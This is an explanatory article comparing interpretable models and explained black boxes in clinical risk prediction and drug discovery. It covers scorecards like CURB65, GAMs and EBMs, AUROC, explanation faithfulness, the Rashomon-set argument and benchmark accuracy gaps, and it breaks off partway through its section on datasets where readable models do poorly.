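# Interpretable Models in Medicine and Drug Discovery: Accuracy, Explanations and the Evidence Needed Before Use

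## Interpretable models, explained black boxes and what counts as deployment

Interpretable machine learning builds models whose workings people can follow. A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases, such as the records of patients who did or did not survive an infection, and then uses to make predictions about new cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate risk and read scans, and drug companies use them to predict which molecules will bind to a target or damage the liver. Some of these formulas fit on an index card. Others, called black boxes, contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can trace how a given input led to a given output. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can read.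 Others hold that a black box is good enough if it has passed careful tests.

An interpretable model is a model built so that a person can read how its inputs lead to its output. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe how to train one: the computer looks for the model with the smallest value of

average error + C × (penalty for being hard to read)

where C sets how much accuracy the builder would give up for simplicity. The penalty depends on the field. With a table of lab values it might count how many inputs the model uses. With X-rays that would be pointless, since a model that used only five pixels would be no easier to understand.

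A black box is a model too complicated for a person to follow, or one whose owner keeps the formula secret. A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, give each input an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The meaning of "explainability" varies between writers. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the term for both readable models and post hoc methods.

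### One patient, scored twice

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman arrives at hospital with pneumonia. She no longer knows what day it is. Her blood urea is 9 mmol/L, she breathes 24 times a minute and her blood pressure is 118/70. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends a five-item scorecard called CURB65 for adults in her position.

| CURB65 gives one point for | Her value | Points |
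|---|---|---|
| New confusion | Yes | 1 |
| Urea over 7 mmol/L | 9 | 1 |
| 30 or more breaths a minute | 24 | 0 |
| Systolic pressure below 90, or diastolic 60 or less | 118/70 | 0 |
| Age 65 or more | 72 | 1 |
| Total | | 3 |

Three points put her in the high-risk band, with a risk of death above 15%, and the guideline suggests considering inpatient care. Her doctor can redo the sum at the bedside. If the laboratory corrects her urea to 5, the score falls to 2, the risk band becomes 3% to 15%, and care at home under hospital supervision becomes an option. The doctor can also see that the card has no line for blood oxygen, so if her oxygen is low, the doctor knows that the score has not counted it. NICE asks doctors to combine the score with clinical judgement, and a readable card makes that fairly easy.

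Now suppose that the hospital also runs a black box fitted to 300 items from the electronic record. It puts her risk of death at 21%, and below the number is a list headed "important factors": urea, age, confusion, past admissions, albumin. The list looks like the scorecard, but the 21% did not come from adding it up; a second method produced the list by probing the model. If the urea result was wrong, the doctor cannot use the list to recalculate the risk, and someone has to run the model again. The list also doesn't show how the model used past admissions. Perhaps many admissions raise the risk, or perhaps they matter only in people over 80. Rudin and colleagues have a similar complaint about heatmaps on scans, which they compare to a real estate agent who attributes the price of a house to its roof and backyard without explaining how either affected it.

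Machine learning can produce scorecards. An algorithm can search directly for the best small whole-number weights, though this is difficult. Fitting decimal weights and rounding them is easier, but it can erase the combined contribution of many small weights. For example, if the weights are 5.3, 6.1 and many values around 0.3 or lower, rounding leaves only 5, 6 and zeros.

### How readable models produce a prediction

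A sparse decision tree is a short flow chart. Each fork tests one condition, such as whether urea is over 7, and the patient's values lead down a single path to a leaf, which holds the prediction. "Sparse" means that the tree has few leaves, which the training algorithm usually enforces by adding a fixed penalty for each one. Older algorithms choose forks one at a time from the top and never revise them, whereas newer ones search over whole trees. Rudin and colleagues show that on a classic benchmark called Monk 2, an older method produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69% test accuracy, while a newer method produced one with 9 leaves and 73%. Trees can also represent how one variable's effect depends on another, so urea can matter a great deal in confused patients and not at all in the rest.

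A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input. Its standard form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome (for this patient, her probability of death), β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that converts one input into a contribution. The link function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can sensibly be added, normally the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the starting value is −3.2 and the curves give +0.5 for her age, +0.6 for urea, +0.7 for confusion, +0.2 for breathing rate and −0.1 for blood pressure. The total is −1.3, which corresponds to a probability of 21%. The black box gave the same figure, but here the doctor can see how much each input contributed. If the urea curve gives −0.1 at a value of 5, correcting the laboratory error lowers the total to −2.0 and the risk to 12%. A scorecard is a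 special case of a GAM in which every curve is a step function with whole-number values. A plain GAM cannot give urea more weight in confused patients. That requires a term that depends on both inputs, which a reader can inspect as a colored grid.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM built from many small decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first EBM software in *InterpretML*. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes how training works. In each round, the algorithm grows a shallow tree on the first input alone, fits a tree on the second input to the remaining error, and continues through the inputs, then starts again. Each tree makes only a tiny correction, so the order of the inputs does not matter. Because each of these trees uses a single input, the software can merge thousands of them into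 one readable curve per input, such as urea, and store each curve as a lookup table. To make a prediction, it looks up one number per input, adds the numbers and applies the link function. It can also find and add useful two-input terms automatically, but these make the model somewhat less simple.

### What AUROC measures

Most comparisons between readable models and black boxes rely on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts death, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. *Development and validation of a new scoring system for prognostic prediction* compared CURB65 with a new five-item score in pneumonia patients aged 65 and over. CURB65 had an AUROC of 0.672 and the new score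 0.809, so they put roughly 67 and 81 out of 100 such pairs in the right order. Anyone reading the CURB65 scorecard can see that its age item cannot help to rank these patients, because they all get the point for it.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every predicted risk makes the risks wrong but leaves the AUROC unchanged. AUROC also depends on which patients are in the sample. Rudin and colleagues cite an example from fertility medicine in which the reported AUROC was too high because the sample contained many obvious cases that almost any model would rank correctly.

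### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

AUROC measures the quality of predictions, so explanations need separate measures, and three are common in the literature. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how right an explanation looks to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or the model is retrained.

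An explanation can be faithful to the model without seeming plausible to an expert. Lago and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights patient information printed in the background of a scan. A radiologist would find it absurd, but if the model did use the printed text, the heatmap is faithful and has exposed a serious fault. The opposite case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, suggest that it may be the worst outcome when someone has to act on the explanation, because nothing about it looks wrong.

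Instability in importance rankings often arises from correlated inputs. Urea and creatinine are blood tests that tend to rise together when the kidneys fail, so a model can use either one and predict about equally well. Retraining the model from a different random starting point may swap their places in the list of important factors. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Each list may accurately describe its own model and still be a poor guide to what matters in the patient.

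### Four reasons to want interpretability

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that researchers keep proposing explanation methods without stating their purpose, and argue that researchers should evaluate each method against its purpose. Explanations have at least four purposes in medicine and drug discovery, and evidence that an explanation serves one can be worthless for judging whether it serves the others.

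Developers looking for errors in a model need explanations that are, above all, faithful to it, since an explanation tuned to look medically sensible would hide the errors they are looking for. The natural test is whether people who have the explanation find and fix more errors than people who don't. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this test precise by scoring an explanation used for debugging by the repaired model's accuracy on new cases.

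An explanation meant to help a doctor decide whether to accept a prediction should lead doctors to accept more of the correct outputs and reject more of the wrong ones. Only a study of doctors working with and without the explanation can measure that. An explanation could pass this test without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it but learn nothing about how the model works. In practice, an unfaithful explanation is unlikely to be this helpful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested the reasons that clinical language models gave for their answers. Of 156 symptoms, only 19.2% had driven the answer, and the figure for anatomical findings, the best category, was 31.8%. A doctor who checked these reasons would therefore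 mostly be checking findings that had not driven the answer.

People contest a decision after it has been made. Suppose the pneumonia patient does not get a critical care bed and her family objects. They need a faithful explanation of that decision, in terms they can compare with her record, and they need to know which facts would have changed the result. An explanation method that is faithful for 95% of patients may not have been faithful for her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contestability, which concerns a prediction already made, from recourse, which concerns what a person could do to get a better one. This distinction affects what the explanation should include. Freiesleben and König point out that age may be an excellent ground for a complaint, even though nobody can act on advice to become younger.

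Scientists want to learn something about nature, and this is the most demanding of the four. Suppose a model predicts liver toxicity and its attributions point to a particular ring of atoms. This doesn't show that the ring causes the damage, because the attributions describe how the model works rather than how the world works, a distinction Rudin draws explicitly. The toxic compounds in the training data may all have come from one project whose molecules shared that ring, in which case the ring would predict toxicity without causing it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would still point to the ring. Evidence about the cause has to come from outside the model, first from established chemistry and then from a new experiment, such as making the same molecule without the ring and testing it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) reach a similar position, in different terms, in *Interpreting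 "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They call a model interpretable if people can follow its structure and explainable if they can connect it to existing knowledge of the field, and argue that a genuine discovery needs both.

### What deployment means in each setting

How much evidence a model needs depends on what people will do with its output. "Deployment" usually means putting software into service, but people start to rely on models at different points in medicine and drug discovery.

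In medicine, a model is deployed when it is used in a patient's care. A risk score that affects whether a patient goes home is deployed, even if a doctor makes the final decision, but one that sits unread in the record is not. Lago and colleagues note that the vast majority of AI models now in use in healthcare assist a person, so the result depends on both the model and the person reading its output. For example, a seizure score called 2HELPS2B, which was produced by a machine-learning algorithm, gives hospital patients 0 to 7 points based on their seizure history and five patterns in their brain recordings. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how the total determines the length of continuous monitoring: at least 1 hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and 24 hours for anything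 higher. The score alone does not give anyone a diagnosis, but a wrong total could end the monitoring before a seizure occurs.

In drug discovery, a model is deployed when a team uses it to decide which compounds to spend money and use animals to test, long before a regulator reviews the drug or a patient takes it. A team might rank 5,000 candidate molecules by predicted toxicity, make thirty of them and give three to rats. The model has then shaped the whole project, although no one outside the company has seen it. A bad compound that was ranked highly will probably fail in the laboratory, where the team will notice, but a good compound ranked near the bottom never gets made, so nobody discovers the error. An explanation may be most useful for these rejected molecules, if it lets a chemist see that the reason for a low rank makes no sense.

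In drug manufacture and regulatory submissions, a model is deployed when people rely on its output to judge safety or quality. A factory might use a model of sensor readings to decide whether a batch of tablets can ship, or a company might cite a model's output as part of its case that a dose is safe. The person relying on the model is often an inspector or reviewer who had no part in building it, so regulators ask about the context of use, meaning the specific question, decision and setting for which people will rely on the output. A company that used the toxicity model to rank molecules and later cites it in an application has deployed it twice, and the evidence that justified making thirty compounds may be much too weak to support a safety claim.

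## The argument that accuracy need not be given up

Rudin thinks that for most problems of the kind hospitals have, a readable model can predict as well as a black box, and she has worked with several colleagues on a mathematical argument for why. Breiman, a statistician who had helped to develop decision trees, argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He called this the Occam dilemma, after the old advice to prefer the simpler explanation.

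### Breiman's Occam dilemma

Breiman's main evidence compared single decision trees with random forests. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, each on a randomly altered copy of the data, and lets them vote. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow a vote among 100 trees. The single trees came from CART, an algorithm that Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. These are some of the error rates on new cases:

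| Dataset | Single tree | Forest | Share of errors removed by the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |

A second example used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, was wrong for 17.4% of patients, and a forest was wrong for 12.3%. The regression was only slightly better than predicting that everyone would survive, which would have been wrong for 20.6%. Breiman also ran the forest on one input at a time, and either of two closely related inputs gave an error of 14.3%. A forest with one input amounts to a single curve, which anyone can plot. More than half of the forest's advantage over regression could therefore be achieved without a black box, and the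 remaining two percentage points correspond to about three patients.

Breiman advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model. To understand the hepatitis forest, he shuffled the values of one input among the patients and measured how much the error rose, an early form of post hoc explanation. He knew this might not satisfy doctors, because his biostatistician friends had told him that doctors would choose a model they could interpret over a more accurate one.

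### Rudin's reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs such as age or urea. She criticises a widely used chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no units, and the curve is not based on data. She also objects to comparing a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network and attributing the difference in accuracy to interpretability.

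Her other objection is that these comparisons use a fixed dataset, whereas people working on real problems keep correcting theirs. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. This is one project, described by someone who worked on it, but it shows how a readable model can end up more accurate than a black box that nobody knows how to correct.

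Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that another of Breiman's observations undermines his dilemma. Breiman had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime. An analyst who wants the best equation that uses five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets of variables to choose from, and many of the resulting equations will have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman used this to criticize statisticians who treated one well-fitting equation as the truth. Rudin instead concludes that with so many good models available, some are probably simple.

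Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, made much the same point to Breiman in a comment published in 2001. He wrote that all his models with between 27 and 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and that a long scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm.

The full argument runs as follows:

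1. Many outcomes, including many clinical ones, are noisy, meaning that patients with identical records can have different outcomes.
2. Noise leaves many models about equally good.
3. Simple classes of model can closely approximate complex ones.
4. Some near-best model is therefore simple.
5. Modern algorithms can find it.

### How noise hides differences between models

Suppose a black box classifies 800 of 1,000 test patients correctly. Its measured accuracy is 80%, and the standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from having tested these patients rather than others, is

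√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points. Another 1,000 patients from the same hospital could easily have given 78% or 82%. A scorecard that gets 79% is therefore not clearly worse, and neither are the many other formulas that land within a point or two of the black box. If the task were so predictable that the best model reached 99%, the standard error would be only 0.3 points, and a rival with 96% would clearly be worse.

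This doesn't prove that the scorecard is as good. A real difference of one point means ten more patients in every thousand classified wrongly, and a test on 100,000 patients, with a standard error of 0.13 points, would detect it. Testing both models on the same patients also helps, especially if the models rarely disagree. Suppose that, of the 1,000 patients, the black box alone is right for 15 and the scorecard alone is right for five. The black box is again one point ahead, but now the difference is more than twice its standard error. Noise and small test sets make models hard to tell apart, so a tie is not enough to show that a simple model is nearly as accurate.

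### The Rashomon set and the packing argument

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give conditions under which simple models must exist among the good ones. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose error is within a margin ε of the best:

R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here L(f) is the average error, or loss, of model f, and f* is the model with the lowest loss in the class. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class. If the class is finite, this is the fraction of its models that are near-best.

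Now take a complex class, such as deep decision trees, that contains a simpler class, such as trees with few leaves. The argument makes two assumptions. Every model in the complex class's Rashomon set must have a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ. The loss must also change smoothly, so that for some constant K,

difference in loss ≤ K × distance between the models

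If the loss is the gap between a patient's predicted risk and what happened (1 for death, 0 for survival), K is 1, because moving a prediction by 0.01 changes the loss by at most 0.01. If the loss instead counts wrong answers, a small change in a prediction can change it much more, since moving a patient's predicted risk from 49% to 51% can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Suppose the best complex model has a loss of 0.150 and ε is 0.020, so the Rashomon set contains every model with a loss of up to 0.170. If δ is 0.01 and K is 1, a complex model with a loss of 0.155 has a simple model within δ of it whose loss is at most 0.165, so the simple model is also in the set. Next, choose as many good complex models as possible that are all more than 2δ apart, and draw a ball of radius δ around each. The balls don't overlap, and each contains at least one simple model. If the balls lie inside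 the Rashomon set, the set must contain at least as many simple models as there are balls. The largest possible number of balls is called the packing number, and a larger Rashomon set has room for more of them.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that every complex model has a simple model close to it. Applying this assumption to the best complex model gives a simple model that is at most Kδ worse, even if the Rashomon set is tiny. A larger set provides more simple models to choose from, which helps a hospital that also wants its model to meet other requirements, such as a predicted risk that never falls with age.

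How closely a simple model can match the true pattern depends on the problem. Semenova and colleagues collect results from approximation theory, which studies how well one kind of function can approximate another. A model that gives only ten different risk values can stay within 0.05 of any function whose values lie between 0 and 1, but the group of patients who get each value may be very complicated to describe. For models that divide the range of inputs into N cells fixed in advance, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving that error takes 1,024 times as many cells. A small model avoids this problem only if the true pattern is fairly simple.

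Some simple model classes cannot approximate certain patterns. For example, suppose a high dose of a drug harms light patients, a low dose fails in heavy patients, and the other two combinations are safe. A tree with four leaves can reproduce this pattern, but no plain GAM can.

Semenova and colleagues also looked for the effect in 38 public datasets. They ran five algorithms on each, ranging from logistic regression to random forests, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven levels deep. Wherever the ratio was large, all five algorithms performed similarly, to within about five percentage points. A large ratio meant that about one tree in 10³⁹ was near-best, and a small one meant one in 10⁴² or fewer. These fractions are hard to interpret by themselves because nearly all possible trees are useless. A bigger concern for medicine is that algorithms could differ by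 about five points and still count as similar, and the margin ε was also five points. In the test of 1,000 patients above, five points is 50 patients, or almost four standard errors. These experiments support the theory, but they don't show that simple models match black boxes closely enough for use in a hospital.

### From noise to simpler models

The packing argument starts from a large Rashomon set but leaves its origin unexplained. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) use four steps to trace the set to noise.

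Noise first makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of patients, and clerical errors then flip a random 10% of the recorded outcomes. The model now appears to misclassify 18%. The variance of a right-or-wrong loss is the error rate times the accuracy, so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.15.

Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new patients. For models in the Rashomon set of the whole population, with probability at least 1 − q,

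true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/q) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/q))

where n is the number of training records, |R| is the number of models in the set and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 records, a million models and q = 0.05, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.15 raises this limit from about 6.6 points to 8.2. Nobody can calculate it for a real problem, because it depends on the whole population, but it shows what noise does.

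Analysts then hold back part of the data, see that their complex model does worse on it than on the training data, and switch to a simpler one. Semenova and colleagues imitated this by adding noise to four real datasets and using held-back data to choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen tree became shallower as they added more noise.

The last step is that the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio. Adding a level to a decision tree creates many more bad trees than good ones, so the fraction of good trees falls as trees get deeper. The researchers proved this for trees under certain assumptions and also observed it in 14 datasets. Because a larger fraction of the simpler class is good, an even simpler class may also contain good models, by the packing argument.

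The weakest part of the argument is the link between noise and the number of good models, which Semenova and colleagues acknowledge rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. In their tests on 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees rose on average as they flipped more labels, but randomly flipped labels are a simple kind of noise. Most steps in the argument also measure error by counting right and wrong answers, while the packing theorem uses a smooth loss. Extending the noise results to other kinds of loss remains an open problem.

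The limit also depends on the amount of data, falling from 8.2 points with 1,000 records to about 0.7 with 100,000. An analyst with the larger dataset has far less reason to abandon a complex model, even though the outcomes are just as noisy. The argument is therefore more convincing for a study of a few thousand patients than for a national database.

Hospitals also need the chosen model to stay near-best when their patients change. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a model within ε/2 of the best on one population stays within ε of the best on another, as long as the populations differ by no more than ε²/8 on a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. This guarantee covers only small changes. If ε is four percentage points, the limit is 0.0002, and a rise in the death rate from 20% to 21%, with nothing else changed,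 would exceed it. The guarantee also only compares the model with the best one available, so it could hold even if every model got worse.

### Images, language and molecules

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, where the correct label is partly a matter of chance. She treats image recognition and language as problems without this noise. For example, if a photograph contains a chair, it always contains a chair. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both fields, but says they have not made a comparable difference for noisy problems and cannot.

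Breiman's table fits this distinction fairly well. The forest made only 4% fewer errors than the single tree on the diabetes data, where a quarter of the predictions were wrong whichever method he used, but 73% fewer on the letters data. The breast cancer data look more like the letters data. The single tree was right 94% of the time and the forest halved its errors, so medical problems are not always noisy.

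Rudin states two conditions, that there is enough noise and that the simpler class of models can represent the complex one well enough. Noise alone is not sufficient. For example, whether a patient will die within a year is a very noisy outcome to predict from a chest X-ray, so many neural networks may predict it equally well, but no short formula in the brightness of individual pixels is likely to come close to any of them.

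Breiman describes noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, so how noisy an outcome is depends on what people measure. If a hospital adds heart tracings and genetic data to its table of lab values, some of what looked like chance may become predictable, but the new inputs may be harder to summarize in a short formula. A scorecard that matches the best black box on 20 lab values could fall behind when both use the richer data.

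The argument is probably harder to make for drug discovery than for clinical risk prediction. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated rule determines the labels without any noise. A molecule's structure largely determines whether it binds to a given protein under fixed conditions, and much of the noise comes from laboratory measurement. The rule connecting structure to binding can be very complicated. Chemists therefore have less reason than doctors to expect a simple model to be among the best, unless they can describe molecules by properties that make the rule simpler.

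The same reasoning explains why it is hard to summarize an existing black box. A black box normally gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs contain no noise. Rudin and colleagues conclude that a simple model that imitates it will usually lose accuracy, even where a simple model fitted to the real outcomes would not. For the pneumonia patient, a scorecard trained to copy the hospital's black box might match it poorly, even if one trained on actual deaths might do as well as the black box.

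The labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are not noisy, yet almost any method can classify the digits because the classes are far apart.

### Finding the simple model and reading it

We can prove that a good simple model exists without knowing which one it is. Semenova and colleagues noted in a 2019 paper that finding the best sparse tree or whole-number scorecard can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. CART is an older algorithm that doesn't search over whole trees, so its B for prediction may reflect the limits of CART rather than of trees in general.

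Newer algorithms do much better. On a set of loan applications, Rudin and colleagues found a tree with seven leaves in 8.1 seconds and a GAM with 11 inputs in 3.15 seconds, and both were about as accurate as the black boxes they tried. One way to speed up the search is to train a black box first and consider only the thresholds it uses. Another algorithm, TreeFARMS, lists every sparse tree in the Rashomon set. CART rarely produces a tree on that list, even when it is run many times on different parts of the data. Researchers are still reducing the computation needed to produce these lists, most recently in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026). The last premise is therefore well supported for small trees, scorecards and GAMs on ordinary tables. Having many good models creates a different problem, since their explanations for the same patient may conflict.

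Builders can also run several standard algorithms, as the 2019 paper by Semenova and colleagues suggests, to check with little effort whether a simple model is worth searching for. The search is more likely to be worthwhile if all the algorithms perform about equally well, though some datasets in that study had similar scores and small Rashomon ratios.

The theorems also use "simple" in a technical sense. A class is simple if it is small or inflexible by a mathematical measure, whether or not anyone can read its members. One of the 2019 theorems illustrates this. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 complex models are near-best, and that someone picks 526 of the 100,000 at random and calls them the simple class. The chance that this class contains no near-best model is 0.99⁵²⁶, or about 0.5%. But if the original models were neural networks, the 526 are neural networks too, and nobody can read them.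 Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial and use it to build intuition. To get readable models, one has to choose a readable class, such as trees with at most seven leaves, and the approximation assumption then has to hold for that class.

Rudin and Breiman disagree partly because they count different models as simple. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a GAM or an optimized tree, and suspects that Breiman had only linear models and CART trees in mind. For example, a linear model has to add the same amount of risk for every year of age, while a GAM can keep the risk flat until 60 and then raise it steeply. Rudin's argument is much stronger under her wider definition, so a hospital that insists on a score with five whole-number items may lose some accuracy.

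Very short models give people fewer chances to enter data wrongly, an advantage that ordinary tests miss. Rudin describes COMPAS, a secret formula with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending. If people enter each input wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 5% for a five-item scorecard. This matters less if a computer takes the inputs straight from the record, although the record may also contain mistakes.

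### Whether a general trade-off exists

In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. They contrast this with fairness, where mathematicians have proved that certain statistical definitions are incompatible. A similar proof would need a precise definition of interpretability, but the term's meaning varies between fields. A weaker claim is easy to prove. If every model in a simple class also belongs to a more complex class, the best simple model cannot be more accurate than the best complex one. With limited data, though, an algorithm may not find the best complex model, and the difference in accuracy between the two best models need not be large enough to matter.

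Grote and Buchholz hold that accuracy and interpretability truly trade off only if people cannot have both and neither choice is clearly better. They argue that one of these conditions is often not met, depending on the field and the purpose of the model. When a table of meaningful inputs contains enough information, a model may be able to be both accurate and interpretable. People cannot have both with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but the choice is easy. Scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses to check by experiment, so they should use the most accurate model.

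Medical images are harder because doctors want accurate diagnoses but also need to know when to distrust them. Grote and Buchholz point to a neural network for mammograms that compares parts of each image with typical examples it has learned and is nearly as accurate as the best models. They admit that this changes the meaning of "interpretable", since the network is not simple but reaches its results in a way that a radiologist can recognize. They also think that Rudin's approach leaves out too much, because machine learning is most useful where the data are unstructured and the inputs have no obvious meaning.

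Their AlphaFold argument depends on somebody checking the predictions. Nobody checks the predictions for molecules that a drug company's model ranks too low to make, so the case for choosing a model for its accuracy alone is weaker there.

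## How large the accuracy gap is when measured

In recent comparisons, the best readable models score within about two points of the best black box on most tables of patient data, where a point is 0.01 of AUROC. The gap is far larger on some datasets, and the evidence is thinner for images and molecules. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts an older finding by the statistician Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a popular collection of public datasets. For example, if predicting that every patient survives is wrong for 20% of patients and the best black box is wrong for 10%, a model with 90% of that improvement is wrong for 11%.

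### Tables of records

The usual black-box models for tabular data are gradient-boosted trees. Software such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost builds small decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. EBMs learn in much the same way, but a tree in XGBoost can combine many inputs, so the trees can't be merged into a separate curve for each input.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared both kinds of model on 24 real datasets and 16 artificial ones. Each test held back a fifth of the data and used only the rest to choose the model's settings, and every fifth took its turn. These are the averages for the real datasets:

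| Model | Mean AUROC | Mean number of components |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | 0.8980 | 134 |

A component is a leaf in XGBoost or LightGBM, an entry in an EBM's lookup tables, or a single rule, pattern or weighted input in the other models. RuleFit extracts rules from a collection of trees and keeps a weighted list of them. Krishnamoorthy developed the two IAIML models, which rely mainly on patterns with one or two conditions. The EBM scores 0.14 points below LightGBM, and the shorter models score about one point below it.

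The EBM beat both tree ensembles on 10 of the 24 datasets, tied with the better one on three and lost to it on 11. Its wins include all four of the medical datasets:

| Dataset | Patients | EBM | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.879 |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 0.843 | 0.796 | 0.781 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.810 |

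Without these four datasets, LightGBM's average lead over the EBM grows from 0.14 points to about 0.7. The near-tie therefore depends heavily on small medical datasets, where a flexible model has few patients to learn from, and the same pattern may not hold for a hospital with 100,000 records. The hepatitis dataset has the same size and death rate as the one Breiman used. With only 32 deaths, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.04, so the EBM's lead there could easily be due to chance. Krishnamoorthy also limited XGBoost to 200 trees of at most four levels, and a wider search might have found a more accurate model.

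Over all 40 datasets, the EBM ranks first, with 0.9188 against 0.9174 for LightGBM. That ranking is less relevant to medicine, because many of the artificial datasets test for pairs of interacting inputs, which EBMs can represent directly.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on GAMs, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Its own comparison is much larger, with 16 interpretable methods, 216 real datasets and more than 700,000 training runs, but it includes no black boxes. It can therefore help someone choose among interpretable models, but it can't measure how much accuracy, if any, they give up by using one. For predicting quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best fairly consistently. For yes-or-no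 outcomes, such as death or survival, no method was consistently best and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which would be, so a hospital building a risk model would have to try several.

EBMs look weaker in *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark of general data that ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. The best version of LightGBM had a rating of 1532 and the best EBM 1292, so LightGBM would be expected to win on about four datasets in five. Elo ignores the size of each win, but the benchmark also compares errors. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. For a model with an AUROC of 0.900, an error 14.4% lower means an AUROC of about 0.914. The gap on this benchmark is therefore fairly consistent, but modest on a typical dataset.

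### Datasets where readable models lose badly

The loss in accuracy is large on some datasets, though averages hide it. In Krishnamoorthy's comparison, the EBM scored 0.857 on a wine-quality dataset and LightGBM scored 0.910. On phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds, the EBM scored 0.926 and LightGBM scored 0.961. Phoneme has only five inputs, so a sum of curves and grids can fall short even when there are few inputs.

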